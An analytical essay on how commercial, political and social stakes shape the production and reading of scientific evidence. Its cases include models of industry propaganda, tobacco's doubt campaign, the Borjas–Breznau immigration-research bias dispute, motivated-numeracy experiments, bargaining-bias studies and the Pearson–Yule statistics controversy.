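Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model of this process in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. Scientists compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, then share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers who start out sceptical learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every result in which the new treatment happened to do badly. Under many settings, the scientists correctly agree that the new treatment is better while the policymakers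 become nearly certain that it is worse.

The propagandist depends on small studies. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, it will fail in most patients in about 26 percent of studies with 10 patients, about 13 percent of those with 100, and less than 0.1 percent of those with 1,000. A propagandist that pays for its own research should therefore divide it into the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it could in theory run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures.

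For a propagandist, sharing other people's results is often more effective than producing new ones. It costs little, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry science. A larger scientific community can make matters worse, because it produces more misleading results while each policymaker still listens to only a few scientists. Journalists can unintentionally have a similar but weaker effect. In a version of the model where a journalist replaced the propagandist and always reported one study on each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

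The policymakers in this model are naive, which limits how widely it applies. They take each result at face value and may count the same study twice if it reaches them from two sources. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective. Real officials sometimes discount what a manufacturer sends them, as American regulators did with Shell's study of 69 workers. The model shows that selective sharing can work on people who do not allow for it, but it does not estimate how common such people are.

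Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, ask how much an industry should spend on such a campaign. In their model, citizens treat the industry's reassurances as if they were independent studies, and the government follows public opinion. Citizens' beliefs then follow a simple formula:

citizens' odds of harm = scientists' odds of harm ÷ rᵐ

Here r is the likelihood ratio of one genuine study and m is the number of reassuring items that the industry pays for. If r is 4 and scientists put the probability of harm at 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1), two items lower the citizens' odds to 9 to 16, a probability of 0.36. Once scientists reach 0.99, the industry needs nearly four items to keep citizens at 0.36. The industry therefore spends more as the evidence against it grows, then stops abruptly when the cost exceeds what it can save.

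The model predicts sudden reversals, and Bramoullé and Orset think this fits the history of tobacco and climate change. DuPont's change of position on CFCs may be another example. But the model treats an industry as a single lobby, so it cannot explain why DuPont moved before its competitors. It also assumes that the industry's aim stays the same, whereas DuPont had come to see regulation as profitable.

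Bramoullé and Orset find that a government that wants citizens to feel safe may fund research partly because ambiguous findings make it easier for the industry to reassure them. They also find that an independent funding agency always reduces the resulting losses.

### Organised doubt about tobacco

The best-documented campaign of this kind began in the 1950s. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, reconstructs it from company documents that became public through lawsuits in the 1990s. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* told its many readers about the link between cigarettes and cancer. The next year, researchers reported that mice developed tumours after cigarette tar was painted on their skin. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and agreed in December 1953 to counter such findings with science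 of their own.

Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest. The Zócalo essay notes that much of the research in the committee's later pamphlets had no connection with the industry. Hundreds of studies had found a link between tobacco and cancer, but dozens of sound studies had not, so the committee only needed to choose which ones to publicise.

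Oreskes and Conway argue that the campaign delayed regulation. It probably did, but the size of its effect is hard to establish. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was a deeply rooted habit, including among doctors and legislators, and that the companies gave politicians a good deal of money. Change might have been slow even without the campaign. They offer their model as support for Oreskes and Conway's argument because it shows that the strategy could work without those other causes, but they accept that a model cannot show that the strategy did work.

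Passive smoking suited the strategy especially well. Later reviews put the increase in risk at 20–30 percent, much less than the increase from smoking itself. *Effect of passive smoking on health*, a BMJ editorial, explains that researchers needed very large studies to detect such a small risk, so they relied on combining the results of many studies. Some individual studies will miss a risk of that size by chance, so anyone who wants to deny the harm can quote genuine research.

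### Telling strategy from sincere belief

A company may publicise a reading of the evidence because it is useful, because its managers believe it, or both. The reading looks the same in public in each case, so readers need other evidence to identify the motive.

Private records that contradict public statements are the most direct evidence, and on active smoking they are damning. According to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease when they began their campaign. Bramoullé and Orset cite documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson indicating that the industry created its research committee for public relations, although it had told the public that the committee would fund independent research.

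Other documents are less clear than they first appear. A 1978 report for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, recommended developing and publicising "clear-cut, credible medical evidence" that other people's smoke does non-smokers no harm. This shows the authors wanted a particular answer before the research existed, but people who sincerely thought passive smoking harmless would also have wanted credible evidence of it.

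*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines an article that Philip Morris commissioned from a consultant. It compares an early draft, a late draft and the published version, and reviews company executives' comments on the early draft. The conclusions about secondhand smoke changed across these versions. If a conclusion changes after the sponsor comments but the medical evidence stays the same, the sponsor's wishes are the most likely explanation, although executives may occasionally be right that an argument is weak.

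By these tests, the earlier chemical cases look different from tobacco. Shell's own laboratories found the mouse tumours, and the company argued openly about what they meant. DuPont's scientists recommended limits on CFC production in an internal review before the company supported limits in public. This does not prove that either company was completely candid, but neither case shows the gap between private knowledge and public denial found in the tobacco documents.

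The absence of such documents proves little, because few industries have had to open their files. Historians and lawyers who search a huge archive for damaging memos are also selecting evidence. One employee's memo does not establish what a company believed, so a pattern across many documents, or a finding shown to have reached senior managers, deserves much more weight.

Private records also cannot reveal sincere bias. A history of the subject in the James Lind Library describes a study that compared 274 trial protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the reports that followed. The investigators had reported outcomes selectively, depending partly on statistical significance, yet they denied holding anything back. Some may have been lying, but others may have dropped results that seemed uninteresting and then forgotten them.

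Finding sincere bias requires comparing the standards a party applies to welcome and unwelcome evidence. Shell, for example, set a much higher bar for calling dieldrin a carcinogen than for accepting 69 healthy workers as evidence of safety. It also helps if a party says in advance what evidence would change its mind. Zachmann, Gadebusch Bondio and colleagues note in *Evidence Contestation* that critics of climate science often say they would accept its conclusions if the evidence were better. Such a statement is hard to assess until the critic specifies what evidence would be enough. DuPont's early promise about CFCs was hard to assess for the same reason.

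### Bias without commercial money

Campaigners, regulators and academics also have stakes. A campaign group that has fought a chemical for years may lose supporters if the chemical proves safe, and a researcher who has built a career on a hazard has a reputation to protect. In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) gave that name to distortion that serves ends people see as righteous.

In *Do Scientists Mislead?*, the economist Jayson Lusk quotes figures from an analysis of how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks. Each study had reported both statistically significant and nonsignificant effects on weight. Of the papers citing one study, 84.3 percent exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces obesity, and 12.7 percent described the findings accurately and completely. For the other study, the figures were 66.7 and 33 percent. Only four papers understated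 the evidence.

These counts are good evidence of distortion but weak evidence of its motive, because scientists often prefer positive results whatever the subject. An example in Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* supports this doubt about motive, although the page presents it as white hat bias. Among 437 articles that cited a major trial of remdesivir, a COVID-19 treatment, 55.8 percent mentioned only benefits and 6.4 percent mentioned only harms. Remdesivir is a commercial drug, so the preference for positive results helped a company in this case.

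The American Beverage Association publicised Cope and Allison's findings in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*, which is itself an example of selective sharing by a party with a stake. The findings may still be correct.

*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for reviewers, replies that claims of white hat bias are considerably overstated and that financial conflicts matter more. It cites a review in which industry-related studies of sugary drinks were far more likely than independent studies to report weak or no harm, with an odds ratio of 57.3. This ratio does not show which group's findings are nearer the truth. If independent researchers exaggerated the harm and industry researchers understated it, the ratio would reflect both errors. By contrast, *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?*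 suggests that academics in nutrition risk stigma if they take a position that suits industry, but it calls its account of the causes "pure guesswork".

Passive smoking is again a useful test, because the harm was real but some of the arguments used to show it were open to criticism. When the EPA assessed secondhand smoke in 1992, critics complained that it had relaxed its usual standard of statistical significance and left out a large new American study. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who later co-wrote a paper with some tobacco-industry funding, recalls in Quillette's *Dogmatism Data and Public Health* (2023) that his early data showed no clear association between passive smoking and lung cancer. He drew no conclusion because he had few cases and expected any effect to be small. He complains that others treated poor studies as further proof of harm. His funding is a reason to check his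 account, but not to dismiss his complaint, since people can use weak evidence to support a true conclusion as easily as a false one.

Oostrom's study of drug trials avoids much of the difficulty of deciding who is biased, because some of her comparisons are between rival companies testing the same pair of drugs and don't require treating academics or governments as neutral. The funding effect was larger in these comparisons, as one would expect if each company's published trials favoured its own product. A similar test for white hat bias would need the unpublished results of academics and campaign groups, and scientists of every kind often leave null findings unpublished.

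## What experiments show about political views and the analysis of data

Even when Oostrom compared rival companies' trials of the same two drugs, the trials had different patients. An experiment can remove such differences by giving all the researchers the same data. In 2018 the sociologist Nate Breznau and two colleagues recruited teams of one to three researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. Before the analysis, they asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Nearly half strongly favoured relaxing them, and fewer than one in ten wanted them tougher.

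Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect in 17 European countries. The team then extended the analysis as it thought best, using several waves of an international opinion survey and several measures of immigration.

### How far the teams disagreed

The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. Breznau later reanalysed their results with the Harvard economist George Borjas. The two report in the magazine City Journal that more than half of the models showed no clear effect, a quarter suggested that immigration reduces support for social programmes, and 17 percent suggested that it increases support.

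Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, found that researchers' expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted their teams' results. They also coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 percent of the variance in the numerical results remained unexplained.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could choose among measures of immigration and six policy areas. For example, immigration might weaken support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, replied that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell is right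 that some of the teams were not really contradicting each other. But a minister who asked whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state could still have received any of these answers.

When results vary this much, opposite findings from the same data are weak evidence that either analyst has a stake. The variation also makes it easier for anyone who wants a particular answer to find it. Suppose a ministry wants to show that immigration increases support, and commissions ten models from impartial analysts. If each model has an independent 17 percent chance of giving that answer, the ministry has about an 84 percent chance of getting at least one that it can quote.

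### The association with views on immigration

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for political influence in the work of 158 of the researchers, who had formed 71 teams and estimated 1,253 models. They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing the laws. With two exceptions, they classed a team as anti-immigration if even one member clearly wanted tougher laws, because few researchers did. The figures below come from *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). An estimate is the change in the probability that a person supports social programmes as the immigrant share of the population rises.

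| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Models in the lowest tenth and significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Models in the highest tenth and significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average peer rating (standardised) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differ by only 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau weighted the teams equally and adjusted for their size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines, the gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. The adjusted gap is about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates, but it is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15.

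It is unclear how large an effect on public opinion these numbers represent. The published article reports them as the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share, but an earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024), reports the same numbers for a ten-point rise. The earlier version is more plausible, because under the published one an estimate at the 10th percentile would mean that a five-point rise in the immigrant share lowers public support for social programmes by about 35 percentage points. The comparison between teams does not depend on the units.

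Breznau's original study had found no such association partly because it held the teams' methods constant. If researchers' views affect their choice of method, and the method affects the result, then comparing teams that used the same method hides the influence of their views. Borjas and Breznau are right about this, and they identified five choices that seemed to matter most:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one index
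- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

No single choice had much effect, but combinations of them accounted for 0.058 of the 0.085 gap, or 68 percent. On another measure of the teams' views, the figure was 54 percent. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Such choices plausibly matter. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* reports that results in that field depend more on which countries and years researchers include and how they define outcomes than on their control variables.

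The 68 percent is probably too high. Borjas and Breznau scored each combination by the average estimate of the models that used it. They had 58 combinations and only 71 teams, so some combinations may have belonged to a single team. Such a team's score would be its own result, so its choices would "explain" that result whatever it was.

Other participants also rated the teams' designs from written descriptions, without knowing who had proposed them or what they had found. Moderate teams received the best ratings. Strong views may lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau point out that reviewers may instead have favoured conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the null result everyone had started from. The ratings also did not correspond closely to how extreme the results were. Anti-immigration teams most often reported large, significant effects, yet their designs received higher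 ratings than those of pro-immigration teams.

Prior beliefs do not seem to explain the association. The researchers' views on immigration policy were almost unrelated to whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes (correlation −0.08), and their expectations were not significantly associated with their estimates.

In City Journal, Breznau and Borjas write that "the average impact of this skew was small" but that the extremes stood out. In their scientific article, they call the effect "numerically important". The first description fits the raw averages and the second fits the adjusted gap, so the choice between them depends on whether the adjustment was justified.

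### Whether the association survives reanalysis

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they were an artefact of three modelling decisions. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their argument at length.

The unadjusted data show no clear link between a team's views and its average estimate. In the supplement, with each team weighted equally and no controls, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. The gap becomes clearly significant only after Borjas and Breznau control for discipline. Statisticians call this pattern *suppression*. It can be genuine, for instance if the disciplines with the most pro-immigration researchers also favour methods that give low estimates,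 which would hide the effect of their views. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines differ in their methods and perhaps in their politics. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that this does not explain why discipline should hide the association.

The next objection is to how Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines. Some of their categories were so narrow that they contained only one team. A regression with controls for discipline compares teams within the same category, so a team alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of political views. This coding effectively excluded four teams and their 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to bring them back, the association was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they measured the outcome and weighted the models as Breznau's 2022 study had. The association was significant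 in only three of the 84 models they tried: the original specification and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the charge of a "coding error" is false and that they see no reason to correct their conclusions. A check in their supplement gives them some support. It controls only for the lead author's discipline, using six broad categories, which should leave fewer teams alone in a category. The gap is still 0.068, with a standard error of 0.028. But broad categories describe mixed teams less accurately, and the check keeps the outcome measure and weights that the critics also dispute.

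In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas also argue that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased themselves, because the two have checked more than ten studies and found fault with all of them. This is a poor argument, because people tend to check studies they already doubt, and a critic's record does not show whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

Both sides claim to have tried the reasonable alternative models. Borjas and Breznau found a significant association in 88 percent of their 883 models, while their critics found a significant association in under 4 percent of 84 models. For comparison, *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes a study of 17 economics papers in which an average of 51 percent of robustness tests stayed significant. Neither set of models is likely to be a neutral sample of the possible models. Borjas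 and Breznau also used a lenient significance threshold of 10 percent instead of the usual 5. The blog post *The new rule in economics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) mocks this choice and the 20 percent threshold in their reply, but accepts that even a weak estimate is some evidence of direction if nobody selected it.

The strongest remaining result is that pro-immigration teams rarely reported large negative effects. Without controls, they were 12 percentage points less likely than other teams to do so (standard error 4 points). The objection about disciplines does not affect this comparison, but those about outcomes and weights might. Borjas and Breznau also describe their whole analysis as exploratory, because Breznau's original experiment was not designed to test for political bias. The finding is therefore suggestive, while the evidence for a shift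 in the average estimate is too fragile to rely on.

Neither finding can establish that political views caused the results, because the researchers' views were not randomly assigned. It also isn't obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want. A commenter on the Stats and Society post notes that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. Even if the association is real, it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. In the main regression, researchers' skills, experience, discipline, team size and views on immigration together account for only about 7 percent of the variance.

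### Partisans and a table about gun control

Political views can also affect how people judge other people's research. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which reviewers received the same study with different conclusions. In 1975, left-leaning psychologists rated a manuscript more highly when it reported that student activists had better well-being than other students. In 2022, Norwegian researchers judged an invented study's design more favourably when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, found both ideological bias and deference to authority in a randomised experiment with 2,425 economists.

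The best-known experiment of this kind is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table and asked what it implied. For some participants, the table described a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

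Of the people who used the cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of those who did not, so people did better without it. The cream can seem to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number in the table, and most participants got such questions wrong. Other participants saw the same numbers, but labelled to show whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that did or did not ban carrying concealed handguns. The experimenters also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked.

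People who scored well on a separate numeracy test did better on the skin-cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun-control problem, partisans did better when the correct answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at about 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 points for people with high numeracy. They concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer their political group prefers.

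The finding that numeracy worsens political bias has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, though Kahan and Peters soon reported a successful replication. Connor and colleagues (2020) gave Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration. Participants again did better when the data suited their politics, but the most numerate were not more polarised. Neither Persson and colleagues (2021), in a preregistered replication, nor Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), with a large probability sample of Americans, found that numeracy made the bias worse. Mathematical skill may not protect people from political bias, but there is little reason to think it makes them more biased.

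Even the basic pattern could arise among readers who don't want a particular answer, because liberals and conservatives expect different results from gun control. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a study will find that bans reduce crime, and knows that her first glance at a table is right 70 percent of the time. If the glance suggests that bans reduce crime, the odds that it is right are 4 × 7/3, or about 9 to 1, and she can reasonably stop. If it suggests the opposite, the odds are 1/4 × 7/3, or about 0.6 to 1, so she should suspect that she has misread the table and check it. A reader with the opposite expectation would check the opposite result. Checking helps most if the reader can do the arithmetic, so this could also explain why Kahan found a larger gap among numerate people.

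Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make a related criticism of this type of experiment. Experimenters randomly assign the evidence but not the participants' politics, and people with different politics also have different prior beliefs. An experiment therefore has to separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of what people want to be true.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Michael Thaler designed an experiment to separate the influence of political preferences from that of prior expectations. He asked Americans factual questions on political topics and had them answer each with a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that either always told the truth or always lied then told them whether their number was too high or too low. Since participants considered both messages equally likely from either type of source, the message gave them no reason to trust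 or distrust it. They still tended to trust messages that favoured their own party. Prior expectations cannot easily explain this, so political preferences probably have some influence of their own.

### Assigning people a side

Experimenters can randomly assign people a stake more easily than a political outlook. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review several experiments that randomly assigned stakes in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues gave students the documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Each student played either the motorcyclist or the driver and could earn real money by negotiating a good settlement. If a pair failed to agree, a judge's decision would set the payment, and both sides would lose money to legal costs.

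Before negotiating, the students predicted the judge's award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the driver. The other side did not see these predictions, so exaggerating them would not have helped in the negotiation. Roles were assigned at random, so differences in prior belief or character cannot explain the gap. Being on one side of the case caused the students to read the same documents differently.

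A second experiment varied whether the students learned their side before or after reading the documents. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,500 when students learned their side before reading, but by only about $7,000 when they learned it afterwards. The share of pairs that failed to settle was also lower in the second group, at 6 percent compared with 28 percent. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise as people take in the evidence.

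The experiments do not separate the effect of the financial reward from the effect of being assigned a side. A student who had to argue for the motorcyclist might have looked for points in his favour even without the reward. This may matter little for a company or ministry, where the same people often have both a stake and a case to argue.

### From the laboratory to ministries and firms

Given these experiments, it is reasonable to expect some bias in officials and executives who are trying to be accurate, because they usually know which side they are on before they read the evidence, as the more biased students did. Babcock and Loewenstein also report a study of experienced negotiators in Pennsylvania, in which leaders of teachers' unions and school boards listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions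 listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This study is weaker evidence of causation because the researchers did not assign the negotiators to sides, and some negotiators may have chosen districts that suited their campaign.

The size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. The students had little to lose by misjudging the award, whereas a chemical company that wrongly dismisses a hazard may build the wrong factory or lose a lawsuit, so it has a strong reason to be accurate. But its managers may have defended the product for decades among colleagues who share their stake, which could increase their bias.

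Organisations also divide tasks that the students did alone. DuPont's scientists assessed the ozone evidence, its managers decided what to support, and its shareholders had the most money at risk. A salaried scientist may gain little from a reading that suits the company but lose a lot by giving bad advice. A government department can challenge others with different stakes, as Britain's Department of the Environment did over acid rain. Experiments on individuals and pairs cannot show whether such arrangements correct a bias or let the most powerful person choose the reading.

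Everyone in the bargaining experiments also received the same documents, but companies and ministries can choose much of their evidence, and people differ in what they look for. Justwan and Baumgaertner (2025), in *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, found that more liberal and more reflective respondents were more inclined to collect comprehensive statistical evidence. Two parties could therefore reach different conclusions even if each judged its own evidence fairly.

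The students also made their predictions privately and for a reward, so the gap between their predictions probably reflects sincere bias. Public positions can be much further apart because they may also be strategic.

Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague also reduced the bias by asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap in predictions shrank from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. A ministry could easily ask its officials to do the same, although people who have defended a position for years may be less willing than students to take it seriously.

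## When a stake explains a belief: the dispute within science studies

Historians can't assign people a side at random, as experimenters can, so they have to study people who already had one. In the 1970s several historians and sociologists at the University of Edinburgh tried to show that social interests had shaped what scientists believed, including beliefs that turned out to be right. Other scholars in science studies soon objected to their method. In this debate, an "interest" is broader than a stake and includes research goals and the standing of a social class as well as money and power.

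### The symmetry principle

David Bloor, a philosopher in the Edinburgh group, argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, which is known as the *symmetry principle*. Many earlier sociologists had looked for psychological, economic or political causes only when they thought a belief was mistaken, and had assumed that evidence alone explained other beliefs. Martin and Richards (1995) call this earlier approach a "sociology of error" in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision Making*, a survey of how social scientists study technical disputes.

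Suppose a historian attributes Shell's doubts about the mouse tumours to its pesticide sales. To be symmetrical, she must also ask what duties, training and commitments led EPA officials to the opposite reading, even if she thinks they were right. She may conclude that evidence was the main cause on both sides. But she cannot cite what scientists later concluded as a cause, because nobody knew it at the time.

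The principle is a rule of method and does not imply that both sides are equally right. An air accident investigator can study the maintenance records of planes that landed safely as well as those that crashed without treating the two outcomes as the same. Martin and Richards describe a more radical, constructivist school, whose members hold that the truth of a scientific claim comes from what scientists do and not from nature, but a historian can follow Bloor's rule without accepting that view.

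Barry Barnes, in *Interests and the Growth of Knowledge* (1977), distinguished an open interest in predicting and controlling the world from a hidden interest in justifying a social position. Steven Shapin used interests to explain a dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh in the 1820s. Phrenology held that the shape of the skull reveals a person's mental faculties. Its supporters came largely from outside the university elite and used it to argue for social reform, while professors were prominent among its opponents. The two sides even disagreed about what they saw in dissected brains, and Shapin argued that their social aims helped explain that disagreement.

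### Pearson, Yule and the measurement of association

Donald MacKenzie, who wrote his doctoral thesis in the same group, tried to trace the influence of social interests on mathematics. Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics at University College London, was also a eugenicist. He wanted the state to encourage people he considered fit to have more children and others to have fewer. George Udny Yule, his former student and assistant, did not share his enthusiasm for eugenics. The two men disagreed about how to measure the association between two attributes when the data record only whether each person has them.

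Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, begins with smallpox. In Sheffield's epidemic of 1887–88, 3,951 vaccinated patients recovered and 200 died, while 278 unvaccinated patients recovered and 274 died. Yule's measure, Q, compares the product of the two counts that fit an association with the product of the two that do not:

Q = (3,951 × 274 − 200 × 278) ÷ (3,951 × 274 + 200 × 278) = 0.90

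Q, a rescaled odds ratio, is 0 when there is no association and 1 when every vaccinated patient recovers or every unvaccinated patient dies. Yule valued it because doubling the number of vaccinated patients does not change it if their recovery rate stays the same. The number of vaccinated people depended largely on how actively local authorities enforced the law, and Yule thought a measure of association should not depend on that.

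Pearson instead imagined a continuous quantity behind each attribute. Behind recovery lay "strength to resist small-pox", and behind vaccination lay how effective it had been. He assumed that the two quantities jointly followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the table simply cut each of them in two. He then calculated how strongly the quantities must be correlated to produce the four counts. Yule called the result the normal coefficient, and statisticians now call it the tetrachoric correlation. For three sets of smallpox cases that Yule discusses, the two measures give these values:

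| | Sheffield | Leicester | Two London hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated patients who recovered | 95.2% | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| Unvaccinated patients who recovered | 50.4% | 88.0% | 56.4% |
| Yule's Q | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Pearson's normal coefficient | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Both measures show a strong association everywhere, but they put Leicester and the London hospitals in opposite orders.

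Pearson's method has an advantage if its assumption holds. For two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.5, Q is 0.60 if a researcher divides each at its midpoint, but 0.71 if the researcher counts only the top tenth of each as having the attribute. Pearson's coefficient is 0.50 both times, so researchers can use it to compare traits that have been divided at different points.

Yule thought the assumption made no sense for smallpox, whose victims "are all equally dead". No one could check it either, because four counts are too few to determine the shape of a distribution. Eye colour was a fairer test, since it might well depend on a continuous quantity of pigment. Pearson had taken a table that sorted pairs of brothers into eight eye colours, divided it once between light and dark, and obtained a correlation of 0.5169. If his assumption were right, moving the dividing line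 should have made little difference. Yule moved it and got values from 0.24 to 0.52.

Yule then numbered the eight colours as if they were equally spaced and calculated an ordinary correlation, which came to 0.28. He admitted that this method "sounds rash", so he checked how the estimate changed when he merged the colours into fewer classes. In an artificial normal table with a true correlation of 0.30, the estimate rose from 0.19 with two classes to 0.26 with eight. In the real table it fell from 0.34 to 0.28. Yule concluded that the true figure was slightly below 0.28. For parents and children he estimated an average of about a third, whereas Pearson had found about a half.

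A correlation of a half mattered to Pearson because he had found similar correlations for height and other bodily measurements. In a 1903 lecture he used teachers' ratings of brothers and sisters to argue that people inherit ability and temperament as strongly as bodily traits. If that were true, better schools could do little to raise a nation's ability, and it would matter more who had children. To compare teachers' ratings with heights, he needed a measure that put both on the same scale.

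*Statistics in Britain 1865-1930* (MacKenzie, 1981) develops an explanation MacKenzie first published in 1978. He argues that eugenics gave Pearson a research goal, a single scale for the inheritance of every trait, and that this goal led him to the normal coefficient. Yule had no such goal and was content to describe the counts. Eugenics in turn suited the professional middle class because it valued people for the kind of mental ability that professionals could claim. On this account, class interests influenced statistical theory indirectly, through eugenics.

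The link between eugenics and the coefficient is plausible. Pearson and Yule had much the same training and could use the same tables, and Pearson had developed strong political views before he took up the statistics of heredity. But he also used the coefficient for smallpox and diphtheria in the paper that introduced it, and eugenics gave him little reason to prefer it there. An interest in heredity also doesn't require an interest in eugenics. Pearson published much of his work on such tables, including *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* (1912), in a series called "Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution". A biologist with no interest in eugenics might also want to compare the inheritance of coat colour in horses with that of human height.

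The history *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* goes further and argues that scholars have wrongly traced Pearson's statistics to eugenics. It points out that he ran his biometric and eugenics laboratories separately. This is a good objection to the idea that eugenics produced his statistics as a whole, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about one coefficient, since Pearson directed both laboratories.

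The link between eugenics and class is much weaker. MacKenzie himself wrote that Pearson's case provides only "an instance of a 'match' of beliefs and social interests". In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's book, Edwards calls the book's social theory "unnecessary, for where it is successful it is obvious". That seems fair about class, but it is too dismissive about eugenics, because few people would have guessed that a political commitment could affect the choice between two formulas.

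### Objections to interest explanations

Steve Woolgar, in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981), objected that analysts infer scientists' interests from the same conduct they want to explain. If a historian infers from Pearson's papers that he wanted a single scale for all traits, and then uses that desire to explain the papers, the explanation is circular. Woolgar also noted that scientists constantly attribute interests to one another. He thought sociologists should study how people make these attributions and stop adding their own.

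Barnes replied the same year, in *On the "Hows" and "Whys" of Cultural Change*, that Woolgar had changed the question. Describing how people talk about interests, he argued, does not explain why Pearson extended the idea of correlation in one direction and Yule in another. A historian can explain that only by referring to their goals, as people do whenever they explain one another's actions. MacKenzie replied in *Interests, Positivism and History* (1981) that he was interpreting historical evidence, not treating interests as forces that mechanically produce beliefs. Such interpretations, he said, can be well or badly supported.

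These replies are sound as far as they go, but Woolgar's objection still rules out explanations that lazily infer an interest from the conduct it is supposed to explain. The objection has little force when there is separate evidence of the interest. Pearson's political writings are such evidence, because a historian could establish from them that he favoured eugenics without seeing any of his coefficients.

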